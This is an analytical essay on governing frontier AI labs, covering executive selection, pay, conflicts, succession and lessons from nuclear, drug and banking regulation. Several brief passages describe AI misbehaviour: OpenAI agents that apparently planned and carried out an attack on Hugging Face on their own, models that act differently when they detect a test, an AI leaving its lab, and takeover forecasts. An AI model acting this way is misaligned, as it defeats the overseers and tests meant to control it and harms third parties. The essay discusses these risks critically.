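Delaware courts have very rarely had to decide whether directors gave enough weight to a public benefit. The law gives directors wide discretion, and the evidence of a bad decision is usually inside the company. Shareholders who sued would also have to pay for a case that might mainly benefit other people. If they persuaded a court to delay a dangerous but profitable model, their own shares would probably lose value.

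## Choosing, paying and replacing a chief executive

Courts rarely second-guess a chief executive's judgement, so a lab's safety depends heavily on whom the board appoints. Hardly anyone has done the job before, so the board will probably have to choose between a founder, one of the founder's deputies and someone who has run a different kind of company.

### The abilities to look for

| Ability | Where the job calls for it | What a board can check in advance |
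|---|---|---|
| Technical judgement | Deciding whether test results support a release | The candidate's old predictions about AI, compared with what happened |
| Allocating capital | Signing compute contracts before demand is known | Past forecasts, and what the candidate did when one failed |
| Candour with the board | Reporting failed tests and personal interests | Former directors' accounts, compared with minutes and memos |
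| Willingness to stop a profitable launch | Accepting a tester's objection when customers are waiting | Past decisions that cost the candidate money or standing |
| Political skill | Bargaining with a government, or refusing it | References from officials who sat on the other side |

A board can check a candidate's technical judgement and use of capital against records. Candour is harder to check, because a candidate who has misled directors will not offer those directors as referees. The board should find people who left on bad terms with the candidate and ask them for documents as well as opinions.

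Few candidates have ever had to stop a profitable launch, and it is easy to promise in an interview that they would. A board can instead give every candidate the same practice case. For example, a model scores just below a danger threshold, a tester objects, and the launch is four days away. The board can then ask whom the candidate would tell and what evidence would change the decision.

In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed decades of research on hiring. Structured interviews, in which every candidate is asked the same questions, had a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. The higher figure still accounts for only about 18% of the differences in performance, and most of the research concerned ordinary jobs. Even so, a board is likely to learn more about a candidate from the practice case than from a dinner with the chair.

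A sitting chief executive's decisions are better evidence than statements when they involve a sacrifice. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026 because of the work that safety required. That was a real decision, but investors were nervous about AI shares that autumn, so OpenAI may have lost little by waiting. Dario Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is stronger evidence that he would accept a loss, since he knew the threatened penalties beforehand. However, the refusal concerned a contract, and he might behave differently over a launch.

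### Researchers, investors and owners

Amodei trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Demis Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins. His successor at Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is also a researcher. Altman founded a start-up and then ran Y Combinator, which invests in new companies. Elon Musk also runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek came from a hedge fund.

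Scientific distinction doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises the journalist Kevin Roose's view that Hassabis deeply doubted the scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more computing power and data. Altman and Amodei believed in them and gained a large early lead. On this account, Hassabis, the most decorated scientist of the three, misjudged one of the field's central technical questions, while Altman, an investor, got it right.

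Altman had excellent researchers to advise him, including Ilya Sutskever. A chief executive without a research background needs to know whose advice to trust, so the board should interview the candidate's advisers too. A researcher in the job tends instead to overrule the testers because he thinks he understands the model better than they do.

### What studies of experts and founders have found

Amanda Goodall, an economist who studies leadership, found in 2009 that British research universities tended to improve more in official assessments after appointing heads whose research was highly cited. She followed 55 universities over time, which gives better evidence than comparing them once, but an improving university may also find it easier to recruit a distinguished scholar.

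A 2011 study of the highest-ranked US hospitals in three specialities found that quality scores were about 25% higher at those run by doctors. The study covered only very good hospitals at one point in time, so it cannot show that replacing a manager with a doctor would improve an average one.

The evidence on founders is mixed. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach (2009) calculated that an investor who held equal amounts of every large US company led by its founder from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the benchmark by 8.3% a year. After he allowed for differences such as industry and company size, the advantage was 4.4%. But founders whose companies failed early never got into the sample, and boards had already replaced many of the weaker founders.

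Noam Wasserman (2017) studied 6,130 American start-ups and found that a company's valuation was 17% to 22% lower for each further degree of control its founders kept, by staying chief executive or controlling the board. Founders of weaker companies may have kept more control simply because they had more trouble attracting investors who would demand it, or an outsider who would take the chief executive's job.

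All this research measures success for the organisation or its owners. None of it measures whether experts or founders are less likely to harm the public, and there are too few frontier labs to test that statistically. The findings give a board a modest reason to prefer someone who understands the core work, but they don't justify making a founder impossible to remove.

### Pay and shares

Altman earns very little from OpenAI directly. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists $65,638 in pay and an estimated $48,036 in other compensation. Three of the part-time directors who supervised him received $140,000 each. His wealth comes from early investments in companies such as Uber, Airbnb and Reddit, according to *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company* (Burleigh, 2025).

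Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* that Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, only what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old Y Combinator investment. Altman now considers this a mistake and says that having no shares destroyed trust. People expect a chief executive to want money, and when they cannot see that motive they look for another. Asked whether he does the job for power, Altman said that would be "closer to true", and that he wanted interesting, important work.

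Amodei and his sister Daniela each received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders held between 231 million and 244 million shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives the closing price on the first day of trading as $97.17, which made each founder's stake worth $22 billion to $24 billion. A one-cent fall in the share price would reduce the value of Amodei's stake by at least $2.3 million, more than his annual salary.

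The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is voluntary and revocable, according to *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026). Amodei may also vote shares that other people give to two charity funds. If he keeps his pledge in full, he will still have about $4.5 billion in Anthropic at that price. The pledge reduces his personal gain from a profitable launch, but not enough for a board to ignore his financial interest.

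Before SpaceX went public, it granted Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Gerut reports that both require the company to reach certain market values. One also depends on a human colony on Mars and the other on data centres in space, and together they could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion. The data-centre award gives Musk a personal reason to put computing power in orbit even if a site on the ground would be cheaper or easier to inspect.

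A board hiring someone who is not already a billionaire has more freedom in designing the pay. It could hold back part of each year's share award for several years and cancel that part if the chief executive concealed a failed test or a serious incident. It should not give a bonus for launching on time. These terms would have little effect on Amodei, since even a large annual award is small compared with the shares he already owns.

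### Outside investments

Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, but his stakes in other companies still create conflicts of interest. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a list of his holdings shown in court during Musk's lawsuit. At the end of 2025, Altman held $1.7 billion of Helion, a fusion power company, $633 million of the payments company Stripe and $258 million of Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. All three have deals with OpenAI. Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the US securities regulator to scrutinise OpenAI's documents, and a congressional committee asked Altman about the company's policy on conflicts.

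The size of a contract is a poor guide to the size of a chief executive's conflict of interest. OpenAI agreed a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million, so even doubling its value would hardly change his wealth. By contrast, if a deal with OpenAI raised Helion's value by 10%, his stake in Helion would gain $170 million.

Altman, who had a personal interest in Helion, testified that he recused himself "on both sides" from its 2024 agreement with OpenAI and did not sign it. But in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. By the time he recused himself, the directors already knew his opinion, and the staff who negotiated the agreement presumably did too. He left Helion's board in March 2026, when the two companies were discussing a larger deal.

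OpenAI's non-profit reported in its 2024 tax return that it had a written conflict policy, required yearly disclosure and enforced the policy consistently. It also answered "No" to questions about business with its officers or with companies in which insiders held more than 35%. That answer is compatible with the list shown in court, because the commercial company makes most of OpenAI's deals and Altman's stake in Helion would be about 31% at the $5.4 billion valuation that Reuters gives. Directors therefore need to ask about more than the tax form covers.

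Disclosing a conflict of interest is necessary, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more when the estimate was high suggested about $20, and about $24 when they had to disclose that incentive. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough. This was a small experiment with strangers, but a board could make the same mistake if it assumes that disclosing a conflict resolves it.

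A chief executive with a large stake in a supplier should stay out of any deal with it from the moment it is first suggested. Independent directors should choose the negotiators, get competing offers and record why they accepted one. If the supplier is too important for the chief executive to avoid discussing, the board should ask him to sell the stake or give control of it to an independent trustee. A trust can remove the conflict only once the executive no longer knows what it owns.

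Musk's conflicts come from managing several companies at once. In June 2024, CNBC reported that he had told Nvidia to send xAI and his social network X thousands of AI chips reserved for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to put them. That may have been true, but he was deciding which company needed the chips more, and Tesla's other shareholders did not share in xAI's profits.

### Disputed accounts of a leader's honesty

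VandeHei reports that "countless former colleagues" complain that Altman tells different people different things. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, made a similar complaint, and Altman disputes her account.

Musk claimed that Altman "stole a charity", and Altman testified in May 2026 to fight the accusation, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Musk said he had started to lose confidence in Altman and Greg Brockman during negotiations in 2017. Musk, who runs a rival lab, lost the case on timing, so the verdict did not settle whether he was right.

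The former colleagues' complaints deserve more weight than Musk's because several of the colleagues worked closely with Altman and gave similar accounts. Those accounts are not proof, since people who lose an argument often feel misled, and many of the colleagues know one another. Amodei faces a similar dispute over how clearly Anthropic had stated the exceptions to its promise to pause.

Directors can check what the chief executive tells them, rather than only choosing whom to believe. The board secretary could keep a list of factual statements the chief executive makes to directors, and someone independent of management could check a random sample. If 5% of the statements were false, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one false statement (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance. An error may be innocent, so the important question is whether the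 errors tend to favour the decision the chief executive wanted.

### Threats to physical safety

In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors said he carried a document that advocated killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He pleaded not guilty. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) also reports that digital threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May, according to the security firm Liferaft.

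Anthropic spent a further $1.29 million on protecting Daniela Amodei in 2025, and began paying for security for its chief financial officer in 2026. Meta spent about $22.5 million on protecting Mark Zuckerberg, not including private flights. Protection at this level is a reasonable company expense, but it separates a chief executive from ordinary staff and critics, so it becomes more important for directors to talk to employees themselves.

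Threats can be hard to judge. In August a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the police and banned him, and he later said he had been joking. The board should leave such judgements to security specialists, because a frightened executive may overreact or feel obliged to appear brave.

### Preparing for a sudden departure

Morten Bennedsen and colleagues (2020) used stays in hospital to study how much Danish companies depended on their chief executives. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital, while the absence of other senior managers had no similar effect. The declines were larger in fast-growing companies and in industries that rely on skilled people. Most of the companies were far smaller than a frontier lab, but labs also grow fast and rely on skilled people.

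Gerut reports that Anthropic told investors Dario and Daniela Amodei would be "difficult to replace". Daniela Amodei knows the business well enough to take over in an emergency, but she also chairs the board, and the same threat or family crisis could affect both siblings. The directors therefore need a successor from outside the family as well. Some of the best internal candidates may no longer want such a demanding job because they have suddenly become rich. Cameron cites an estimate that about 600 early employees now have more than $100 million each.

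Without a succession plan, OpenAI had three chief executives in three days in November 2023: Altman, Mira Murati and Emmett Shear. Tax records cited by Fortune (2024) show that OpenAI paid Shear $3,720 for 19 to 29 November, although he seems to have run the company for only about three days.

The directors had the legal power to fill the post, but no candidate who both had the staff's confidence and was firmly committed to staying. Google handled a planned change much better in August 2026, though its task was much easier because Hassabis had not been dismissed. It announced Kavukcuoglu's promotion and Hassabis's new posts together, so staff knew immediately who was in charge and that Hassabis was staying.

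A board should keep two succession plans, one for illness or death and one for dismissal, because a loyal deputy may be ideal in the first case but refuse to serve in the second. Each plan should name an interim leader who has agreed to serve, and specify who can approve a release, stop a training run and sign payments in the first week. The interim leader should postpone major releases until the board confirms that he or she has read the safety reports. Directors should rehearse the first few days once a year, including the calls to staff, cloud suppliers and governments.

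### Whether an AI could do the job

The day before OpenAI dismissed Altman, Shear wrote online that most of a chief executive's job was "very automatable", apart from "the occasional key decisions you can't replace". *Emmett Shear, OpenAI’s 3rd chief executive in 3 days* (Williams, 2023) reports that Shear included communication, spotting problems, identifying talent and giving feedback among the tasks AI could take over. In a late 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company run by an AI chief executive.

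Shear's claim looks more plausible now than it did in 2023. An AI system can compare thousands of compute forecasts, read every incident report and draft most of what a chief executive writes. Such a system could have been especially useful in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when one team's warning about agents did not reach the right people. Directors could also use a system outside the chief executive's control to check what he tells them against the lab's records.

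The case against an AI chief executive holds even if the AI is at least as clever as a person. A lab's own model would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to release its successor, how closely to monitor itself or when to shut itself down. Developers cannot yet verify a model's goals well enough to rule out that it would use those powers against them. Using a rival lab's model would avoid some of the conflict but give the rival's technology control over the company.

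The law is also written for human leaders. Delaware requires every director to be a human being. A court can question a chief executive under oath or send one to prison for fraud, but it can't impose a comparable penalty on a model. The same reasoning supports having a person, not a model, responsible for accepting the risk of a release, refusing a government's demand, dismissing an employee who raised a safety concern, and telling victims what the lab's systems did to them.

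Requiring a person's approval achieves little if that person approves whatever the AI system recommends. Before a major release, the board could ask the chief executive to explain, without the system's help, the decision and the best argument against it. If he cannot, the AI is already making the decision for which he will be blamed.

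## How the job differs from running other companies

Most tasks in running a frontier lab have a counterpart in another industry. Heads of drug makers decide whether test results support a launch. Utilities commit to power stations that take decades to pay off, and aircraft manufacturers sell to the same government that certifies their planes.

The table compares a lab with four other kinds of company, using one or two firms as examples. The spending row is only a rough guide because it compares Anthropic's compute bill, much of which is rent, with other companies' purchases of buildings and equipment.

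| | Frontier lab | Consumer technology company | Cloud or chip company | Drug maker | Nuclear operator or aircraft manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a launch | The chief executive, at OpenAI a safety committee, and since June 2026 the US government in practice | The chief executive | The chief executive; the US government for some exports | A regulator, which must approve each drug before sale | A regulator, which licenses each reactor and certifies each type of aircraft |
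| Worst credible harm | Disputed; several lab heads say human extinction | Helping to spread mass violence, as in Myanmar in 2017 | Failure of systems that hospitals and airlines depend on | Tens of thousands of injuries or deaths from one drug | Hundreds of deaths in a crash, or thousands of cancers after a meltdown |
| Capital spending as a share of revenue | 58%, all on compute (Anthropic, third quarter of 2026) | 36% (Meta, 2025) | 23% (Microsoft, year to June 2025); under 3% (Nvidia, year to January 2025) | 5%, plus 17% on research (Pfizer, 2024) | 3% (Boeing, 2024) |
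| Founder control | 50.1% of general votes at Anthropic; a foundation controls OpenAI | A majority of votes at Meta and Alphabet | Under 5% of Nvidia | Rare | Rare |
| Dependence on a few staff | High | Lower; Twitter kept running after losing about 80% of its staff | High in chip design | Moderate, since patents stay with the company | Moderate; reactor operators need personal licences |
| Government's role | Small customer; controls access to some models without published rules | Small customer; brings antitrust and privacy cases | Large customer; restricts exports | Pays for many prescriptions; approves drugs | About two fifths of Boeing's revenue in 2024; certifies and inspects |
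| How well the maker understands the product | Can test its behaviour but not list what it has learned | Knows the code, but cannot explain every recommendation | In detail | Often partly, but trials measure the effects | In detail, though software and human error still cause surprises |

In most rows of the table, a lab resembles at least one of the other companies, but the combination of the first two rows makes it unusual. Drug makers and nuclear operators need official permission because their products can kill many people. Several heads of labs describe a greater danger, yet until June 2026 they could launch a product about as freely as the head of a social network.

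### What technology leaders have faced before

Founders controlled large technology companies long before Anthropic sold shares. Google's founders kept shares with ten votes each when the company went public in 2004, and Mark Zuckerberg did the same at Facebook in 2012.

Other technology companies have also had disputes over internal warnings. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that on 11 of the 12 problems in the study, more of the girls who struggled thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Haugen told the US Senate that the company put profit ahead of safety, which Zuckerberg denied. As in the dispute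 over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, the company held most of the evidence, and outsiders had to argue from the small part they could see.

Technology leaders have also spent decades answering to legislators and antitrust lawyers. Bill Gates testified to the Senate in March 1998, two months before the government sued Microsoft. In July 2020 the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google appeared together before a House committee investigating their market power. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

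Even the fear of losing a few researchers to a rival dates from the early days of Silicon Valley. Brookings cites the eight employees who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Shockley's company never recovered, and former Fairchild employees later founded Intel.

### Larger bills and less predictable officials

A lab's spending is extreme, but other companies are catching up. Alphabet's plan to spend up to $205 billion in 2026 came to about half of its 2025 revenue. The companies differ more in how they pay. Alphabet can draw on a profitable advertising business, while Anthropic's obligations in November were about 11 times its annual rate of sales, and meeting them depends on customers it does not yet have.

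A utility can take on similar risks with more protection than an AI lab, which has no captive customers to charge if it misjudges demand. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion and opened seven years late. State regulators still let the main owner recover about $7.6 billion of its costs from customers, who could not switch suppliers.

Government contracts matter less to a lab than to Boeing. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, well under 1% of the company's revenue.

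Officials' power over launches is harder for a lab to plan around. The executive order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days of voluntary government vetting before a release (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was choosing which organisations could use the latest models, but a White House official told the network that the government does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

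Both accounts could be true if officials make requests that companies are afraid to refuse. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an advocacy group's plan for federal regulation, describes the administration as regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". The White House finished a framework for testing models in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The head of a lab has to guess what evidence officials want, and a good relationship with them may matter as much as a good test result. The head of a drug company faces a stricter regulator but knows what evidence to submit.

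### Leaders who warn about what they sell

Companies with dangerous products have usually played down the danger. In April 1994 the heads of seven US tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Chief executives very rarely volunteer that their main product might kill everyone while they keep building it.

Scientists have given such warnings before. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following February. But few of them had a product to sell, and the pause delayed their work by months without losing them a market. Max Tegmark told Pillay that some lab leaders are facing an "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the development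 of the atomic bomb. However, Oppenheimer worked for a government at war and could not decide when the bomb would be used.

Not every chief executive whose company builds AI models warns about the technology's dangers. Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft has backed OpenAI and builds its own models, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In February 2025 he predicted that the legal system would limit powerful AI before it became a real problem.

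Some people who oversee labs are far more worried. Paul Christiano sits on the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Airlines would stop flying an aircraft manufacturer's planes if one of its directors spoke about them this way.

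An executive who shares even part of this fear has to argue that the world is better off with his company building the product than without. He cannot rely on the usual defence of a hazardous product, that the company believes it is safe. Safety tests cannot settle whether the world is better off, so the board has to judge his reasoning about rivals and governments as well as his reading of the test results.

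### Products that act and help build their successors

Machines have overridden their operators before. In both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Investigators traced the fault to a sensor that gave false readings and to a design that relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing rewrote the software, and US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

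The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face chose the plan themselves and shared it with hundreds of other agents. No engineer had written an instruction to attack. OpenAI can block the route they used and retrain the model, but it has no faulty part to replace and cannot rule out the same tendency appearing in another form.

An essay in the British magazine Prospect makes a related point, though it is otherwise sympathetic to treating AI as an ordinary technology. Its example is Grok, which for about a day in May 2025 brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. This is weaker evidence than the strange behaviour of OpenAI's agents, because xAI blamed a person's unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and there was no such change in OpenAI's case.

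AI systems that help design their successors are also partly familiar, since engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades. But unlike chip-design software, AI agents can decide what to try next and run experiments overnight. As they do more of this work, the chief executive has to manage a danger that begins during research, before there is anything to sell. An AI system, unlike a drug in a laboratory freezer, could leave the lab by itself.

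### Owners who can refuse profit

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation have precedents outside the AI industry. A non-profit foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, with about 28% of its shares and 77% of its votes. The foundation used that power in the autumn of 2025, when the company's chair and six other directors left the board after a disagreement with it. The foundation's own chair, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, then took over as chair of the company.

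The episode is good evidence that a non-profit owner can remove a board quickly without a staff revolt. But the foundation acted because Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and the foundation's own grants depend on the company's profits. The foundation has never had to show that it would give up a successful product for the public's sake.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they lose no money if they block a profitable launch, but they also receive no dividends with which to hire their own experts. This separation of control from financial interest may be new at this scale. No trustee or foundation director at a lab has yet used the arrangement to dismiss a chief executive over safety.

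### Approval before sale

A US drug maker must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The effectiveness requirement dates from 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better evidence, without having to prove that it was harmful.

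The burden of proof in nuclear regulation is the part most worth copying. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals for "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation under which AI developers would have to show that certain risks are below a set level. At present, a lab's chief executive decides what evidence is enough, and officials who object have to find the fault themselves, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

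The FDA's timetable would be much harder to copy. The agency aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, which is longer than many frontier models remain at the frontier. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas labs keep changing their models and connecting them to new tools. A regulator would have to either review every change, which would hold up releases, or review only the first version and miss much of the risk.

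Trials are also poor at detecting very rare failures. If a model completes 10,000 independent test tasks without a serious failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion tasks a day, that would allow up to 300,000 failures. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it detects signs of a test. Drug regulators accept similar uncertainty because a rare side effect harms one patient at a time, but they could not accept it for a failure that might spread between computer systems.

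Requiring approval before a model is sold would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. ARI would therefore apply its rules to models that a lab uses internally as well as those it sells. The rules would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so most start-ups would be exempt.

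### Inspection by competitors

American nuclear utilities inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they created after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. According to a 1991 report by GAO, the congressional auditor, the presidential commission on the accident had concluded that meeting the government's requirements was not enough and that the industry should police its own standards.

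The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends teams that include staff from other utilities to examine each nuclear plant. The results are confidential, but the utilities' chief executives hear them. The executives meet several times a year and must attend when plant evaluations are discussed, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant but knew less about two of his coal-fired units. A poor inspection affects a chief executive more directly when it embarrasses him in front of his peers than when it is only reported to a safety department.

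The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power to close a plant. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed safety problems. Its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. Some members challenged its authority in the first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and a review by senior executives gave it more power. INPO can complain to a company's board, and its pressure has led to leadership changes.

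The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is an example. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO condemned the owner's senior managers in a letter in early 1988, and the chairman and the president soon left. The case also shows a weakness of INPO, which had been pressing the company to improve the plant long before the government closed it.

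Utilities accepted this scrutiny because an accident at one plant could ruin them all, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Reddy, who writes about insurance for AI, adds that each company also has money at stake in the others' safety. Federal law makes every operator help pay for a major accident at any plant once the owner's insurance runs out, up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion across the industry.

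*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article by Bhardwaj, applies the argument to AI labs and describes them as hostages of one another. A disaster at one lab would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But labs have no shared fund for accidents, and they compete much more fiercely than utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a manager visiting another utility could not use what he learned to take its customers. An inspector from Google who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see training methods worth billions of dollars.

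Labs could reduce this problem by sending inspectors to look only at security, incident response and the handling of staff warnings. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power, argues that industry bodies can use expertise that governments lack. The labs already have such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it was founded in 2023 to develop and share safety practices, not to grade chief executives.

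Peer inspection might work even between political rivals. ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) notes that operators set up a world association after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. It included Soviet as well as Western plants, which suggests that American and Chinese labs could share some safety findings without trusting each other's governments. However, nuclear operators created both INPO and the world association only after serious accidents.

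Membership of INPO is voluntary, and several nuclear start-ups have been reluctant to join, according to SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join, as Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reported. INPO's success has also made it easier to weaken government oversight. A senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

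AI labs would begin with even weaker outside enforcement than nuclear operators had, because they have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the voluntary White House Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. The nuclear record supports that view, since INPO's pressure on operators was always backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

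### Supervisors who stay

The largest American banks have government supervisors who follow them all year, read internal documents and question managers. ARI wants a similar team for frontier labs. The team would check whether a lab follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms could eventually help with the first check, but only the government would do the second.

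The plan would also give senior officials an emergency power to halt training, internal use or a release immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable 5 within three days. Instead, Anthropic kept the model offline for more than two weeks while the evidence stayed secret.

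On-site supervision suits AI labs better than approval before sale because much of the danger arises during training and internal use. Unlike evaluators embedded in AI labs, bank supervisors do not need the company's invitation. US law also bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave their agency, from working for a bank they supervised.

However, supervisors with access to a company may still not act on what they learn. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that they had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. At a lab, supervisors might have weeks rather than years to act, and the government would struggle to hire people who could earn many times as much from the companies they were watching.

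Aviation offers a precedent for a more forceful regulator, and even for one that limits how fast a company moves. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and limited production of the aircraft to 38 a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing lost sales, but no competitor could take the whole market by ignoring the rule, because Airbus had years of orders waiting and every aircraft needs certification. The chief executive of a lab under a similar limit would worry about rivals abroad that could release a model the next day.

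### The case that AI is a normal technology

Much of this discussion assumes that the heads of labs are roughly right about what they are building. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They reject the view, which Tegmark expressed to Pillay, that people should think of AI as something like a separate species.

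Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society. AI may find promising drugs much faster, for example, but people still have to run clinical trials. They say many AI chief executives hold the opposite view, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They say some of the industry's harshest critics share this view and concentrate on slowing the technology down.

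On this view, running a lab is important but not uniquely consequential, because society's safety depends more on hospitals, banks and regulators that can withstand misuse and errors than on one person's judgement about a launch. Sceptics can add that lab heads benefit from describing their job in grander terms. An executive seen as someone who might save or destroy humanity gets meetings with presidents, attracts researchers who want to take part in history, and can present an exemption from antitrust law as a matter of survival.

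A claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be true, so the dispute has to be settled with evidence about AI. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents carry out AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the results.

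### The reply from those who expect faster change

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes how much institutions can slow AI down. It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious institutions, set the speed of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. That figure counts doctors who ask for a quick second opinion, so it does not mean medicine has handed over much responsibility. The group's argument about the labs is better. Labs face few rules on using AI in their own research, and nobody is more skilled at using it.

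In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) build on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, the forecasters derive a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. Their models had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

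A group of forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. Their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and they warn that they worked quickly and may have made mistakes. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, so it is hard to accuse him of promoting a lab.

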